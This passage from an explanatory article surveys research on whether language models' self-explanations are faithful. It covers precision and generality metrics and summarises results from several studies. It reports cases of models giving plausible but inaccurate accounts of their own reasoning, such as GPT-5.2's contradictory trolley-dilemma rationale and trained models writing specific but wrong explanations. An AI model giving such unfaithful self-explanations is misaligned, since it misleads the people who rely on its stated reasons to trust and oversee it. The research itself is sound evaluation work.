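precision = share of those questions on which the predicted and actual answers match

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose an explanation implies an answer to six of ten new questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six. Precision is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the four questions without an implied answer don't count. An explanation that implied answers only to reworded versions of the original question could have perfect precision, so a separate measure, generality, measures how varied the questions are.

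One similarity measure is the fraction of words that two questions have in common, ignoring words like "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of the six distinct words that remain. If these were the only two questions, generality would be 0.5.

### The results from 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on factual yes/no questions, with people as the observers. They also had the models choose the better of two replies to a post, with GPT-4 as the observer. These are the precision figures, in percent:

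| Task | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, answer first | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. Reasoning before answering made no consistent difference.

Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, with a correlation of 0.012. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so inconsistent ratings can't fully explain why the first correlation was so low.

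To check the test, Chen and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Such an explanation could still get a high entailment score if it strongly supported the wrong answer.

The study didn't measure how well observers could predict the new answers without the explanations. Some of the 80% or so may therefore come from the original answers, or from observers' own knowledge of the subject.

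### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this baseline. Their predictors see the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, first without and then with the explanation. Because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, they also report the gain as a share of what was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

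They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the changed question describes another real person who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. This avoids nonsensical edits and changes so large that the predictor has to guess what the model knows about a new subject.

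Every model's explanations raised the average accuracy of the five predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5% of the possible improvement. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 10.8 of the 29.6 points possible.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would do by replacing each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example). The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Around nine-tenths of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation.

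Mayne and colleagues interpret the remainder as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

The averages also hide some serious failures. Depending on the model, 6 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation would probably still get a high entailment score, because the stated principle fully supports the first answer.

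Results varied widely by subject, with an average normalized gain of 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse. Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always repeat their own answers, but Mayne and colleagues found that this explained only a minority of the errors in the two models they checked.

### Smaller gains for people

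Hong and Roth, who ran the yes/no experiment with weaker and stronger judges described earlier, also varied how they changed the questions. Some changes replaced a quantity word, turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Others substituted a related word, added a relevant fact or reversed an assumption. For comparison, three language models wrote changed questions freely.

Explanations helped the model judges partly by making them less likely to repeat the task model's original answer. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, its answer-first explanations made the weaker judge repeat that answer 30 percentage points less often on questions GPT-4 had written. On questions with a reversed assumption, they made almost no difference.

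In the human study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy ranged from a 2-point loss on questions written by GPT-3.5 to a 6-point gain on questions with an added fact. The model judge agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so its larger accuracy gains are weak evidence that explanations help human readers.

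### Unusual behavior is harder to explain

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of behavior that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked through models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the input names in a function called randomNum(max, min) suggested a range that the code didn't produce. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

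Five simulators then predicted whether particular edits would change such behavior in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. The models' own explanations did not improve the simulators' predictions over reading the original conversation. After training on the investigator's explanations, the models wrote more specific explanations, but these were often wrong. They helped weak simulators and misled strong ones.

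This doesn't contradict the positive results of Mayne and colleagues. Their questions list the few features that could matter, so a useful explanation only has to identify the important ones. Karvonen and colleagues selected surprising behavior, which is probably harder to explain than a typical answer. Together, the studies suggest that self-explanations are useful for simple decisions but much less useful for strange mistakes, where people may need them most.

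### Rationales compared with highlighted evidence

A rationale can come from a source other than the task model's own account. In their later paper, Hong and Roth compared self-written rationales with verbalized feature attributions, which are sentences reporting the parts of the input that most affected the answer. A program found these parts by altering the passage and measuring how the model's output changed. A fixed template then turned the result into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

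The judge, GPT-5-mini, predicted answers to 1,204 follow-up questions, each about the same passage as the original question. This table shows the gains in exact matches for three small task models:

| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a template | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
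| Same evidence, reworded by a language model | about 2 |
| Most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped more than the model's own after-the-fact explanation, and rewriting that sentence more fluently removed most of the benefit. But the size of these gains depends heavily on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the quoted sentence for Llama-3-8B fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from reasoning written first fell only from 24.0 to 17.9.

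### How leakage changes when the question changes

A rationale that restates the original answer gives the predictor little new information in these tests, because the baseline already includes that answer. For example, a vacuous rationale about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse gives the predictor no more information than the answer "yes" when the next question is about an elephant. But a rationale can leak information in other ways.

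The explanation can contain facts that answer the new question. In Hong and Roth's formal description, the judge sees the passage, but the prompts they print include only the questions, the original answer and, in the second round, the explanation. If the judge did not see the passage, any sentence quoted from it could help. For Llama-3-8B, a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points, while the most influential sentence raised it by 16.9.

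One of the paper's examples shows such a leak. The follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning about the original question includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention that office. From that statement, the judge could correctly predict that the model would decline to answer, without learning anything else about how the model reasons. Giving the judge the passage in both rounds would make the comparison fairer.

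An explanation can also help by reminding the predictor of the model's original answer. Mayne and colleagues found that when the model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected it to change 17 to 39% of the time without explanations and 12 to 20% of the time with them. Some of this improvement may come from real reasons in the explanations, and some from the reminder that the original answer still applies. A vacuous rationale would be a useful control because it could provide only the reminder.

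When researchers hide the names of the possible answers, an explanation can reveal which label stands for which answer. For this reason, the class name "surgeon" alone was the best-scoring explanation in the experiments by Poché and colleagues, even though they tested the simulators on new texts.

### Support for one answer or predictions about others

| | Masked entailment score | Changed-question test |
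|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether the reasons support the answer | Whether the explanation predicts the model's other answers |
| Extra answers from the task model | None | At least one per changed question |
| A false account of the model's reasons | Can score high | Loses accuracy if it predicts the wrong answers |
| Main source of error | The verifier's own beliefs and leaks that masking misses | The choice of changes and the predictor |
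| Open-ended answers | Easy to score | Hard to score, because many answers may be acceptable |

The entailment score takes far less work than changed-question tests and can be applied to a single example. It also measures whether a rationale is a good argument for the answer, which those tests don't. The trained model's admission about the donut predicts its behavior well, but it is a bad argument that eating the donut was acceptable. Readers need a good argument to decide whether to believe an answer, and an accurate account of the model's behavior to decide whether to rely on the model again.

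Changed-question tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, but a model can do well on one set of changes and badly on another. Hase and Potts trained models by rewarding reasoning that let a simulator predict their answers to changed questions. With hints like the one about the donut, this training added about 35 points to a measure that combines detecting a hint's influence with avoiding false alarms. With more general changes written by a language model, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Training also did little for hints that argued against an answer, and the benefit didn't carry over between hints and general changes.

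An explanation that accurately predicts a model's answers may still be unfaithful. Suppose a model predicts a person's income from their occupation, but its explanation cites their education. If every changed question alters both in the same direction, the false explanation will predict the answers as well as the true one. Telling the two explanations apart requires a question that changes occupation or education but not both. A similar test for the noon photograph would be to lower the sun in the picture, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model still answers "noon".
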